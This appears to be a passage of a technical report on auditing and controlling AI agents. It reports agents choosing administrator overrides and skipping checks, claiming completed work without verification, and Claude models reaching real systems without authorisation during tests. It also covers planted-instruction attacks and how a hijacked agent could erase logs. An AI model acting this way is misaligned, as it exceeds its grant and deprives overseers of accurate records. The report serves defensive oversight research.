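| `approvedBy` | The security lead gave the second approval |
| `change` | The identity system reported that the account went from enabled to disabled |
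| `correlationId` | The agent's software, the tool and the identity system all attached this identifier to their own records of the request |

Microsoft recommends most of these fields for any agent log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) adds the policy version, the approver and the observed effects.

The decision depended on the account's records that morning as well as the policy version. If someone in finance took over the account a week later, running the same rule again would give a different answer. The sample log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes a fingerprint of the information behind the decision, so the investigator can check a saved copy of that information against it.

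A missing field can make a rule impossible to check. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) allow for three results when an auditor applies a rule to a log: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the log has too little information to tell. If the company never records approvals, an auditor cannot tell whether any production account had a second approval, however many other events are in the log.

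The log should also record refusals. Without an entry for the refusal at 10:04, the investigator could not tell that the agent had already tried once, or check what it did between the refusal and the approval.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated agent logs and then looked for the policy check behind one of them. A text search returned 79 entries, of which one was relevant, while a search of the policy field returned only that entry. The researchers wrote the queries themselves and compared their system with plain text logs, so a company with a good commercial log tool would probably gain less.

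Researchers disagree about whether to log the model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends recording it, including the plans an agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead record which sources the agent read. They leave out the reasoning because it varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and because the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. For the clean-up, the record of sources is probably better evidence. If a planted description led the agent to propose svc-log-monitor, that record would show that the agent had read the description, while the model's stated reason might be only that the account looked unused.

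### How the trail breaks

When an agent impersonates an administrator, the log entry records only the administrator. If several agents share one service account, the entry identifies neither the person nor the agent. Ganesan lists "missing attribution" as one of four kinds of failure behind real incidents involving coding agents and developer credentials.

The audit trail is also incomplete if the company keeps only the model's text. A model might write "I disabled 140 unused accounts" when one of the requests had failed. Microsoft warns that a log of the model's responses alone is "useless for forensics" because it lacks the tool calls, the scopes and the decisions of the receiving systems.

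*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) measured how often agents' claims lacked proof in 45 real sessions with coding agents. The agents marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing code. For 186 of them (57.8%), the records showed no test or other check between the edit and the claim. The work may still have been correct, but the log could not establish that. In 40 of 3,548 cases, an agent requested a file change that never succeeded, so a log of requests alone would have listed changes that did not happen. The `change` field in the invented entry therefore comes from the identity system, not the agent.

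### What Microsoft Graph activity logs record

Microsoft Graph activity logs list the requests that Graph receives and processes for a company, including those that agents send through the MCP Server for Enterprise. An administrator has to switch on collection first. Microsoft's list of columns covers some of the investigator's questions:

| Question | What the log records | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
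| Who made the request? | User and application | The person's instruction to the agent |
| With what authority? | Scopes and roles in the token | The ticket or approval behind them |
| What was the request? | Method and web address | The body of the request |
| What was the result? | Status code and size of the response | The data returned |
| Which rule allowed it? | Nothing | Policy version and reason |

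To disable a service principal in the clean-up, the agent sends Graph an update with the new value in the request body, which the log omits. The log would show that the agent updated svc-billing-export, but the method and address would be the same if the agent had only edited the description.

A sample record from Splunk, which makes log-search software, has a similar gap. Someone used AzureHound, the BloodHound tool that collects data from Entra, to request a list of a service principal's owners. The record includes the address, the scopes and the size of the response (91 bytes), but no names. A response that short probably means the account had no owner, which an attacker would want to know, but the investigator has to guess this from the size.

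Requests through the MCP server appear under that server's application ID. If an administrator uses two agents with the server, the Graph record may not show which agent made a request.

### Linking the records

Microsoft describes combining three logs to fill some of these gaps. The sign-in log records the request for a token, the Graph activity log records what a program did with that token, and the audit log records the resulting change. Entra's audit log can include old and new values, and Microsoft has added an `agentType` field that shows whether an agent started or performed the operation.

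Entra puts two identifiers in access tokens that help an investigator match the records. The session identifier connects all activity that follows from one sign-in, while the unique token identifier connects only what a program did with one token. Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, demonstrates the method with a test agent that sent a suspicious invoice email for a user in May 2026:

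1. The email log named the agent and the user, but gave a network address that belonged to Microsoft.
2. Graeber used the token and request identifiers to find the matching Graph record, which showed the address the request had really come from.
3. The same token identifier led to the sign-in record, which gave the agent's display name and confirmed its scopes.

Microsoft provides no field that directly identifies this kind of delegation, so Graeber inferred it from two values in the sign-in record, one marking the client as an agent and the other marking the user as human.

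Log entries cannot always be linked. Microsoft notes that some Graph events have no match in the sign-in log for service principals, and that some combined entries in the email log lack the identifiers needed to link them. A ticket system from another supplier would not record these identifiers unless the company arranged it. The company therefore needs its own `correlationId`, which every agent and tool must pass on. The *Singapore Consensus* assigns responsibility for keeping such a trail intact to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents.

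### A hash chain of three entries

The investigator also needs to know whether anyone has edited the log since December. A common safeguard is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and changing even one character produces a different hash. Each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

**hash of an entry = H(contents of the entry, hash of the previous entry)**

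These are three entries from 5 December, with invented hashes that are much shorter than real ones:

| Time | Contents | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:04 | Disable svc-billing-export: refused, no second approval | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 10:11 | Security lead approves | 7c1e | b94a |
| 10:12 | Disable svc-billing-export: allowed | b94a | 2f60 |

If someone changes "refused" to "allowed" in the 10:04 entry, its hash will no longer match the 7c1e recorded in the 10:11 entry. The person could hide this mismatch by recalculating all the later hashes, but then the final one would no longer be 2f60. The investigator can detect the change if another system has kept a copy of 2f60.

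The newest entries are the least protected. If someone deletes the 10:12 entry, the other two still match each other. In tests on a 10,000-entry log, Bindschaedler and colleagues found that a plain hash chain revealed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions they tried, all except the last entry. Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, tested a 600-entry log with an outside copy of the hashes up to entry 400. The copy revealed the deletion when the log was cut to 350 entries, but not when it was cut to 550.

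Saving the latest hash elsewhere more often leaves fewer entries that could be altered undetected. Bindschaedler and colleagues save it on a public blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries. They consider a hash chain in write-once storage enough for a company's internal audits, and reserve the blockchain for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party to keep the record.

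A log can be incomplete even if its chain is intact. If an agent finds an old key in a script and calls the identity system directly, the request may never reach the program that writes the log. A company can look for such gaps by comparing two independent logs. If the identity system's log lists 141 disabled accounts and the policy check's log lists only 140 approvals, one request bypassed the check.

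The chain also does not prove that an entry is true. If an entry gives "unused account" as the reason for disabling svc-billing-export, the chain shows only that nobody has changed those words since they were written. An attacker who takes over the machine that writes the log can also add false entries that fit the chain.

### CATP: recording the decision before the action

A log can also name the wrong policy. If an administrator replaces version 7 at 10:13 and the logging software looks up the version afterwards, the 10:12 entry will show version 8. CATP, which Zhou built for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, avoids this by recording the decision before the action:

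1. The agent's software sends each tool call to CATP, which converts it into a standard form.
2. CATP applies the policy and calculates hashes of the policy and the converted call.
3. It adds the decision and both hashes to a hash-chained log, and waits until the entry is safely on disk.
4. It then allows or blocks the call. If it cannot save the entry, it blocks the call.
5. It can later issue a signed receipt, which an auditor checks offline against an exported part of the log.

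The wait adds a short delay to each call. In return, no call that CATP allows should lack an entry.

Zhou found that a valid signature did not guarantee a correct receipt. Using a test signing key, Zhou made receipts that contradicted the log, for example about the decision or the time. CATP initially accepted five of these receipts and gave the right answer in 8 of 13 test cases. After Zhou added the missing comparisons, CATP got all 13 right. Someone without the signing key could not have exploited this flaw.

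Converting the call can also lose information that no later check can recover. In one test, CATP gave the same hash to a command with the single argument "a b" and a command with the separate arguments "a" and "b", although the two commands produce different output. A similar fault could omit which system an account belongs to, so disabling an account in a test system would look identical to disabling an account with the same name in production.

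Zhou also ran the real agent programs with scripted tool calls. The programs complied with CATP in all eight cases, and none of the blocked calls changed anything. In one permitted case, Codex edited a file but did not send the usual report, so the log showed the permission but not the result. Because CATP's receipts are evidence only of a decision, an auditor needs another record to establish that the action took place.

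### Keeping the agent away from its own log

An attacker who hijacks an agent has good reason to remove the evidence, as the thieves did when they deleted the export job at Cloudflare. The program that writes the log should therefore run under an account the agent cannot use and send entries to storage the agent cannot change. CATP assumes the machine it runs on is trustworthy. A coding agent that can run commands under the same user account might be able to delete the log.

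According to Microsoft, nobody can change or delete entries in Entra's audit log. But anyone with the Security Administrator role can change the settings that send Graph activity logs to the company's storage. The clean-up agent should never have permission to change those settings, because it could stop the collection of new records without altering existing ones.

### Secrets, volume and retention

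A detailed log of the clean-up contains information that the field filter hid from the agent, such as which accounts can write to production. The company therefore has to restrict access to the log as carefully as access to the identity system.

Credentials also end up in logs by accident. Khan and K S found text that looked like credentials in 1,326 of 102,233 raw records, from 16 of their 45 sessions. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes a case in which an agent listed the programs running on a machine, and one program's command line contained a key as a default value. The agent's software then added the whole list to the transcript. A scanner that looks only for text such as `api_key=value` would miss a key in that position.

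Removing a secret from a hash-chained log would break the chain. Khan and K S therefore filter each record before storing it, leaving out prompts, commands and tool output. Their log contained no text that looked like credentials and took up only 20% as much space as the raw records, but an investigator could not read the exact command an agent ran. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead encrypt the details and store them outside the chain, which contains only their hashes. Each event has its own key, so the company can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest.

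The investigator in May 2027 may find no entry, because the agent disabled svc-billing-export 153 days earlier and Microsoft shows customers with a premium licence only the past 30 days of Entra activity. The company therefore needs its own copy of the logs. For Graph activity logs, Microsoft estimates about 15 GiB a month for 1,000 users and 1,200 GiB for 100,000, so a full year would take up roughly 180 GiB or 14,400 GiB. Discarding some records can save money, but a company that discards read requests may never learn that a hijacked agent copied the directory.

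A log query can return no results even when the records exist. Microsoft (2026) warns that this may happen when its service is busy, even if the same query worked earlier. An investigator could mistake the empty result for evidence that the agent did nothing. Microsoft suggests searching a shorter period or copying the logs to a separate workspace.

### From logging to oversight

A log cannot stop an agent, so oversight also requires someone who reads the entries in time and has the authority to halt the agent or reverse its changes. Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, within the limits of what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably meet all three conditions.

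Alerts based on logs often come too late for an agent that works quickly. Graph activity records usually arrive within 30 minutes, but some take up to two hours. The clean-up agent's 15-minute grant could end before anyone received an alert. Some alerts may never come, because Entra marks agents with new `agentType` values that older alert rules do not recognise, as Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* explains.

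In July 2026, Anthropic found three serious incidents by reviewing records it already had. In each, a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 records, and that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment online. Anthropic could reconstruct the incidents from the transcripts, but only after the models had entered the systems.

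Anthropic has since added a classifier that monitors tests as they run, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The classifier looks for signs that a model is trying to escape the test environment or has unexpected internet access. If it finds any, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

A company could also use an AI model to read its audit log, which would be faster than people reading every entry. But if the log includes account descriptions, a planted instruction could mislead that model as well, so the company should not rely on it alone. For the clean-up, the company could send each department a daily list of the accounts the agent had disabled and name someone who could re-enable them. Someone in finance might then have recognised svc-billing-export in December, five months before the export failed.

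## How agents choose privileges and how people approve them

Suppose the clean-up agent tries to disable an account on its list, and the identity system returns an error saying the service is temporarily unavailable. The agent could retry a moment later or use an administrator's override that skips the usual checks. A company can withhold the override, but coarse scopes such as `okta.users.manage` often give an agent more power than its task needs. The outcome then depends on which tool the model chooses and whether the person approving its requests notices a bad choice.

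### Choosing among tools that all work

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's choice of tools with a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 scenarios has a task and six simulated tools. Any of the six can complete the task alone, but three use more privilege than the task needs. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that the other three were sufficient.

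The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, and a second call succeeds. The high-privilege tools work on the first call. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The model Qwen3-4B called the normal enrolment tool and got an error message with an instruction to retry. Instead, it called an administrator's tool, which enrolled the student without applying the usual rules.

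The agent has five turns, and the main measure is:

**over-privileged tool use rate = scenarios in which the agent uses a high-privilege tool before trying every ordinary one ÷ all scenarios**

Six of the eleven models had rates above 30%. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had a rate of 64.9%, compared with 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Size alone does not explain the difference, since the much larger Qwen3.5-397B had a rate of 33.3%.

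Temporary errors made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 went straight to a high-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios. It turned to such a tool in 13 scenarios after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. A reliable identity system would produce fewer such errors than the benchmark, where every ordinary tool fails once.

The models were also more likely to use administrator rights or skip a safety check than to change more records than necessary. Qwen3.5-397B's rates were 42.4% for using administrator rights, 45.7% for skipping a safety check and 13.1% for changing too many records. In the clean-up, an agent may therefore be more likely to mistakenly force an override on one account than to disable a whole department's accounts.

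Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool use. One such method reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged tool use from 64.9% to 27.0%.

In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks and penalized it for using more authority than a task required. On 500 other tasks, the share of attempts with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the share completed safely rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. Those figures come from the best of three training runs. In a smaller check, the models from the other two training runs completed about 86% of attempts safely, compared with 97.6% for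 the best. Tu and Tu recommend using this training alongside permission checks rather than in place of them.

### When the broader tool is more convenient

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much worse on another benchmark, *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which has two separate tests. In the first, models had to choose the narrowest sufficient skill from a list of 20. In the second, they were given a skill and had to choose tools that stayed within its limits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 40.3% of the first test and 56.8% of the second. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 failed 35.5% and 47.4%, and GPT-5.5 failed 51.2% and 62.5%.

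FORTIS judges tool choice more strictly than ToolPrivBench. It counts any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as excess privilege and empty answers as failures, so its rates are not comparable with ToolPrivBench's. But it shows that models choose broad tools even when nothing has gone wrong. When a broader tool was more convenient, such as when it needed fewer details, all ten models failed at least 75% of the time. A clean-up agent might likewise choose a tool that disables every idle account over one that requires it to name all 140.

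Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar case from the company's own work. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. It tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, but an automated reviewer stopped it.

### Telling the agent how powerful each tool is

A model may choose a powerful tool because the description does not make its privilege clear. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested this by running all 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios on eight models in five conditions:

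- The model received nothing extra.
- An instruction told it to prefer the least privilege and to retry at the same level after an error.
- Each tool had a label with its privilege and a cost from 1 to 10, such as "administer, cost 9/10".
- The model received both the instruction and the labels.
- Each tool had a label with its typical response time, to test whether any extra text would change the result.

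Nothing stopped the model from ignoring the labels. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, which improved the most:

| What the model received | High-privilege tool used early | High-privilege tool used after trying all three ordinary ones | Completed safely | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 38.8% | 18.8% | 4.0% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 53.9% | 21.5% | 5.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 43.6% | 39.5% | 7.0% |
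| Both | 2.9% | 36.4% | 51.1% | 9.6% |

The labels alone reduced early use of high-privilege tools by 19.3 percentage points, the largest such reduction for any model. However, in most of those runs the model still used a high-privilege tool later. With labels, it typically tried each ordinary tool once and then used the override, which was unnecessary because every ordinary tool worked on the second call. The instruction to retry improved safe completion more than the labels did, and using both worked best for this model.

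For GPT-5.2, the instruction alone raised safe completion from 50.9% to 68.9%, slightly better than the combination. Without the instruction or any other addition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a high-privilege tool early in only 1.5% of scenarios, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. That is a good outcome when cleaning up abandoned accounts, since they can usually wait another day.

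The response-time labels did not reduce early use of high-privilege tools for any model, so the information about privilege does seem to matter. The privilege labels do not have to be perfect, since most of their benefit remained when 30% of the label values were random in a smaller test on two Qwen models. But in the main experiment, the label values separated ordinary tools from high-privilege ones in every scenario, and real labels, such as Microsoft's coarse privilege levels, may not.

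The newest models in both ToolPrivBench studies are from the generation of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither study tested the Claude 5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models, which may choose privileges better. Parkinson and colleagues did not combine the costs with a budget, so their experiment does not show whether the prices in elastic least privilege would change an agent's plans.

A company can add labels and an instruction with almost no effort, and the evidence suggests that it should. Removing the override from the agent's grant is still safer, because the model then cannot choose it.

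### How often people catch a dangerous request

The company can also have a person approve each sensitive action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user before it runs a command, and Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure does not prove that people are careless.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company to do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

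The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 requests. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they see so many. But testers who clicked through requests quickly may have reached the fiftieth more often, which would exaggerate the effect.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, since it sells Claude Code and published the figures when it announced that the automated reviewer would become the default. The setting was also artificial. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. They knew they were being evaluated, though not what the test was about. An administrator responsible for a live system might well catch more than 13.6%, but she would have to catch far more for her approval to be a reliable safeguard.

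The testers added little to the automated reviewer. They refused only 6 commands that it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Those changes would include disabling an account that can write to the customer database.

Developers' own accounts fit this pattern. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered those questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so respondents may be less careful than they say.

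Some people stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had allowed the agent to take every action without asking.

### Fewer requests

If people tire of approving requests, sending them fewer would at best keep them as alert as they are at the start of a session, when Anthropic's testers still missed about 83% of the dangerous commands.

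In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) directly tested the effect of fewer requests. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

| How the system handled permissions | Average number of requests | Unrequested actions blocked |
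|---|---|---|
| A person approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest to a person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to a person, so people in that group saw the same risks among fewer requests, but they did not block more of those actions. Eighteen requests may be too few to cause much fatigue, but the result is no evidence that a shorter list makes people more careful.

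The group that set rules did worst. Its participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the system asked, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that was asked about every action. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules. Some of these actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. The comparison was also not fully randomized, because later recruits all joined the rules group.

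Reducing the number of requests therefore helps only if a fixed rule decides the cases that people no longer review. The clean-up policy already does this. If 7 of the 140 accounts can write to a production database, the second approver receives only 7 requests. People may examine these more closely, since 76.6% of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they gave closer scrutiny to requests to write, delete or gain more privilege.

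Experienced users of agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Interrupting works for a coding task that someone is watching, but it would offer less protection in the clean-up, where the agent could disable dozens of accounts before anyone reacted.

### Whole plans instead of single steps

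Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. People evidently pay more attention to plans, but they may have rejected them because they wanted a different approach or a clearer explanation, not because they found a danger. Anthropic did not test whether people would notice a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

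Plans make some problems easier to see. For example, if a plan lists both accounts behind a shared backup, the approver may notice the connection. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one step. The plan "disable unused service accounts that have no owner" sounds sensible, but it doesn't show that svc-billing-export may run a yearly job.

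The company can avoid this by attaching the exact list of accounts to the plan, so that the administrator approves the same list that the policy check enforces. She is still unlikely to examine all 140 accounts, so the plan should list the 7 with production access first and require separate approval for them.

### What an approval request should show

An approval request that shows only the agent's next action can leave out the reason to refuse that action. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a person who sees only that request has no reason to refuse.

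The researchers asked 80 volunteers to decide on 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four designs:

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% |
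| The same information, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, because only 20 people used each design. People using the better designs also refused legitimate requests slightly more often. In real work, unsafe requests are much rarer than one in two, so approvers would probably be less watchful than these volunteers.

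The same principles would produce this request for svc-billing-export:

| Part of the request | What the approver reads |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | "Disable the unused ones" |
| Exact action | Disable svc-billing-export |
| Evidence | The owner left on 13 March 2026, but something used the account on 7 May |
| Consequence | Any job that runs under this account will stop |
| Unknown | Whether a job uses the account once a year |
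| How to undo it | An administrator can re-enable the account |

These facts should come from the identity system, because a misled agent could write a persuasive but false summary. The approver can also see exact dates and privileges that the field filter withholds from the agent.

Approval requests should also explain in plain language what a technical command would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its reports to approval requests that did not show how a command would affect the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but can run any code in the file.

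When a task has no single smallest set of permissions, Xu recommends showing the approver the alternatives. What a refusal covers should also be clear. Salerno and colleagues suggest distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. Rejecting the approach would also rule out workarounds, such as removing an account's permissions instead of disabling it.

### An approver who knows the account

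Even a well-designed request cannot supply a fact missing from the company's records, such as the yearly export that perhaps only finance knows about.

None of these experiments compared approvers who knew a system with approvers who did not. The closest evidence comes from Hossain and colleagues, whose participants understood the requests better and approved fewer unsafe ones when they had more information. Someone who knows the account already has some of that information. But familiarity can also make people careless. Practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described paying less attention to requests they had seen many times.

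When an account has no owner, there is no obvious person to ask about it, so the company may have to send the request to the department named in the record. It can then ask each person a question they can answer. Finance can say whether any job still needs the account, including jobs that run once a year, and the security lead can judge whether it should keep its access to the customer database. If finance does not know, the system should record that answer and leave the account enabled until someone has checked, rather than treat the lack of an objection as approval.

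## How much time the controls add

A software check adds between a few millionths of a second and about half a second to a tool call, while a person's approval can add minutes or hours. In the clean-up, the company can therefore save much more time by arranging approvals well than by speeding up the policy check.

### The parts of one controlled call

When the agent asks to disable svc-billing-export, the delay can have six parts. Two papers time several of them separately. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) describes a system that puts checks inside the programs it protects and attaches a signature to every request. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, which checks each call against a signed record, or passport, of what the agent may do.

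| Part | What happens | Published times |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing a token | A server signs a short-lived token | About 0.1 ms for one signature (Rajagopalan and Rao) |
| Fetching attributes | The decision point collects the policy and the facts it needs | 0.005 to 0.3 ms for a stored policy (Rajagopalan and Rao); 20 ms for a passport (Uchibeke) |
| Deciding | The decision point applies the rules | 15 ms (Uchibeke) |
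| Filtering | Software looks for fields or text to remove | 0.03 to 0.4 ms for fixed rules, such as a search for personal data (Rajagopalan and Rao) |
| Logging | The system records the decision | About 9 ms, after the agent has its answer (Uchibeke) |
| Waiting for a person | A second person approves | Not measured |

The agent normally needs one token for a whole grant, so the first part rarely recurs. The others can recur on every call.

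Neither paper timed a lookup in a live identity system. The policy's decision about svc-billing-export depends on whether the owner has left and when someone last used the account. If the company fetches those facts from another service for each call, the lookup could easily take longer than the decision.

### Published measurements

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) times a gateway that checks who sent the latest message and whether that person may make the requested call. The table compares the gateway with other systems, including ARCADE, the database add-on that consults a Cedar server, and CATP, which saves each decision before the agent acts.

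| System | Time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Broker by Dantuluri and Sundi | 0.0026 ms | Checking a token inside one program on a laptop |
| aiAuthZ by Kodathala | 0.006 to 0.030 ms | The gateway's own work |
| ARCADE by Yelisetty and colleagues, ordinary queries | About 0.06 ms | The difference between queries with and without the add-on |
| ARCADE, network test | 5 to 7 ms | The whole query, minus a delay the researchers had inserted |
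| Central system by Liu | 0.26 to 0.31 ms | Extra time to copy a file through a real MCP server |
| Checks by Rajagopalan and Rao, without a language model | Under 1 ms | Signature and policy checks on a local tool call |
| Open Agent Passport by Uchibeke | 53 ms (median) | Lookup, decision, signature and web handling, but not the network trip |
| CATP by Zhou | About 85 ms (median) | Loading and applying the policy, and saving the record to disk |
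| Language-model check by Rajagopalan and Rao | 150 to 500 ms | A model's judgement of whether a request is safe |

These figures are not a reliable ranking, because the two for ARCADE differ by a factor of about 100 even though they describe the same software. In the network test, a query took 5.19 ms with no artificial delay, and most of that time was probably ordinary database work.

The way a company runs a check can add more time than the check itself. The Open Agent Passport's local version needs no network, but its median time is 174 ms, more than three times that of the cloud service, because it starts a separate Python process. CATP also starts a program for each call, which takes 142 to 145 ms even without a policy. Zhou subtracts that time to get 85 ms, but the caller still waits the full 230 ms.

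Kodathala compares aiAuthZ, which takes hundredths of a millisecond, with the passport service, which takes 53 ms. The 53 ms includes a lookup, a signature and handling a web request, so the comparison mostly shows how much time a remote service adds.

Percentages can also be misleading because they depend on the baseline. CATP adds 85 ms, which is roughly 60% over its own baseline but less than 2% of the 4.6 seconds that Liu found a GPT model took to answer a typical request. ARCADE adds only 0.06 ms, but this lengthens a 1.38 ms database read by 4.5%.

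Long policies need not be slow to evaluate. In Yelisetty and colleagues' tests, a Cedar decision took about 0.5 ms with one rule and 1.6 ms with either ten or 10,000 rules.

### The total for a task with 40 calls

Suppose the clean-up agent makes 40 tool calls one after another, and one of them needs approval:

**added time = number of calls × time per check + time waiting for people**

| Control | Calculation | Added time |
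|---|---|---|
| Fast local check | 40 × 0.03 ms | 1.2 ms |
| Cloud policy service | 40 × 53 ms | 2.1 seconds |
| Check that saves a record first | 40 × 85 ms | 3.4 seconds |
| Language-model check | 40 × 150 to 500 ms | 6 to 20 seconds |
| One approval | 1 × 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

The cloud figure leaves out the network. If each round trip took another 50 ms, the total would roughly double to 4.1 seconds.

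The model's own work takes far longer than the checks. At 4.6 seconds for each of 40 requests, the agent would wait about three minutes for the model. The cloud checks would add about 1% to that, and the slowest language-model checks about 11%. One five-minute approval would take longer than all the model's work.

These sums use one typical time for every call, but actual times vary. In Uchibeke's test, 99% of calls finished within 77 ms on the cloud service and within 358 ms on the local version.

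### Waiting for a person

The five-minute figure is an assumption, because none of the timings in these papers includes a human decision. The Open Agent Passport is designed to allow a request, deny it, or send it to a person, but Uchibeke had not yet built the last option as of March 2026.

A company can measure approval times from its own audit log. In the invented log, the agent disabled svc-billing-export eight minutes after its first request and spent nearly all of that time waiting for the security lead. If the agent has to activate a privileged role first, the company should also record when the role takes effect, because some services may not recognise it immediately.

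An approval can come after the agent's access has expired. The agent's grant ends at 10:15, so the agent would need a new grant to act on an approval given at 10:16. aiAuthZ similarly accepts tool calls only for a set period after the user's last signed message. If the approver takes too long, the user has to send another message before the agent can continue.

While the agent waits for an answer about svc-billing-export, it can work through the other accounts, then return to that one when the answer arrives. Sending all approval requests at the start also lets the approver deal with them in one sitting. If seven accounts need approval and the agent asks about them one at a time, at five minutes each, the waiting adds up to 35 minutes and the grant expires long before the end.

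### Four ways to save time

ARCADE can cache the Cedar server's decision and reuse it when the same user makes the same request. Like a token, a cached decision can stay in use after an account changes owner or an administrator revokes the agent's access.

By default, ARCADE clears the stored answers in every database whenever a rule or a record on the Cedar server changes. If any database does not confirm, ARCADE cancels the change. This prevents databases from using outdated answers after a rule changes, but one unreachable database can block an urgent rule that revokes access. A company can instead let changes proceed without every confirmation and accept outdated answers for a limited time.

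Caching would save an agent little time. Even if it removed the whole 20 ms passport lookup, it would save only 0.8 seconds over 40 calls. Caching makes more sense for a database that handles thousands of queries a second.

One approval for seven accounts takes less time than seven separate approvals, but a mistake in it affects all seven. The accounts can also change between the approval and the last action. The company can limit this risk by grouping only the human approvals and still running the software check on every call. At 53 ms per check, this adds less than half a second for seven accounts.

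Running the cloud check only on risky calls would save 1.7 seconds if 33 of the 40 calls only read records and could skip it. However, Surapani and colleagues treat even low-risk reads as needing authorization, and in the clean-up the reads alone can expose the most powerful accounts. Somebody also has to decide in advance which calls are risky, and an attacker will look for the ones that person misjudged.

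A better approach is to run the ordinary policy check on every call and reserve slow checks for changes. Limiting a language-model check to the seven changes would save about 5 to 17 seconds.

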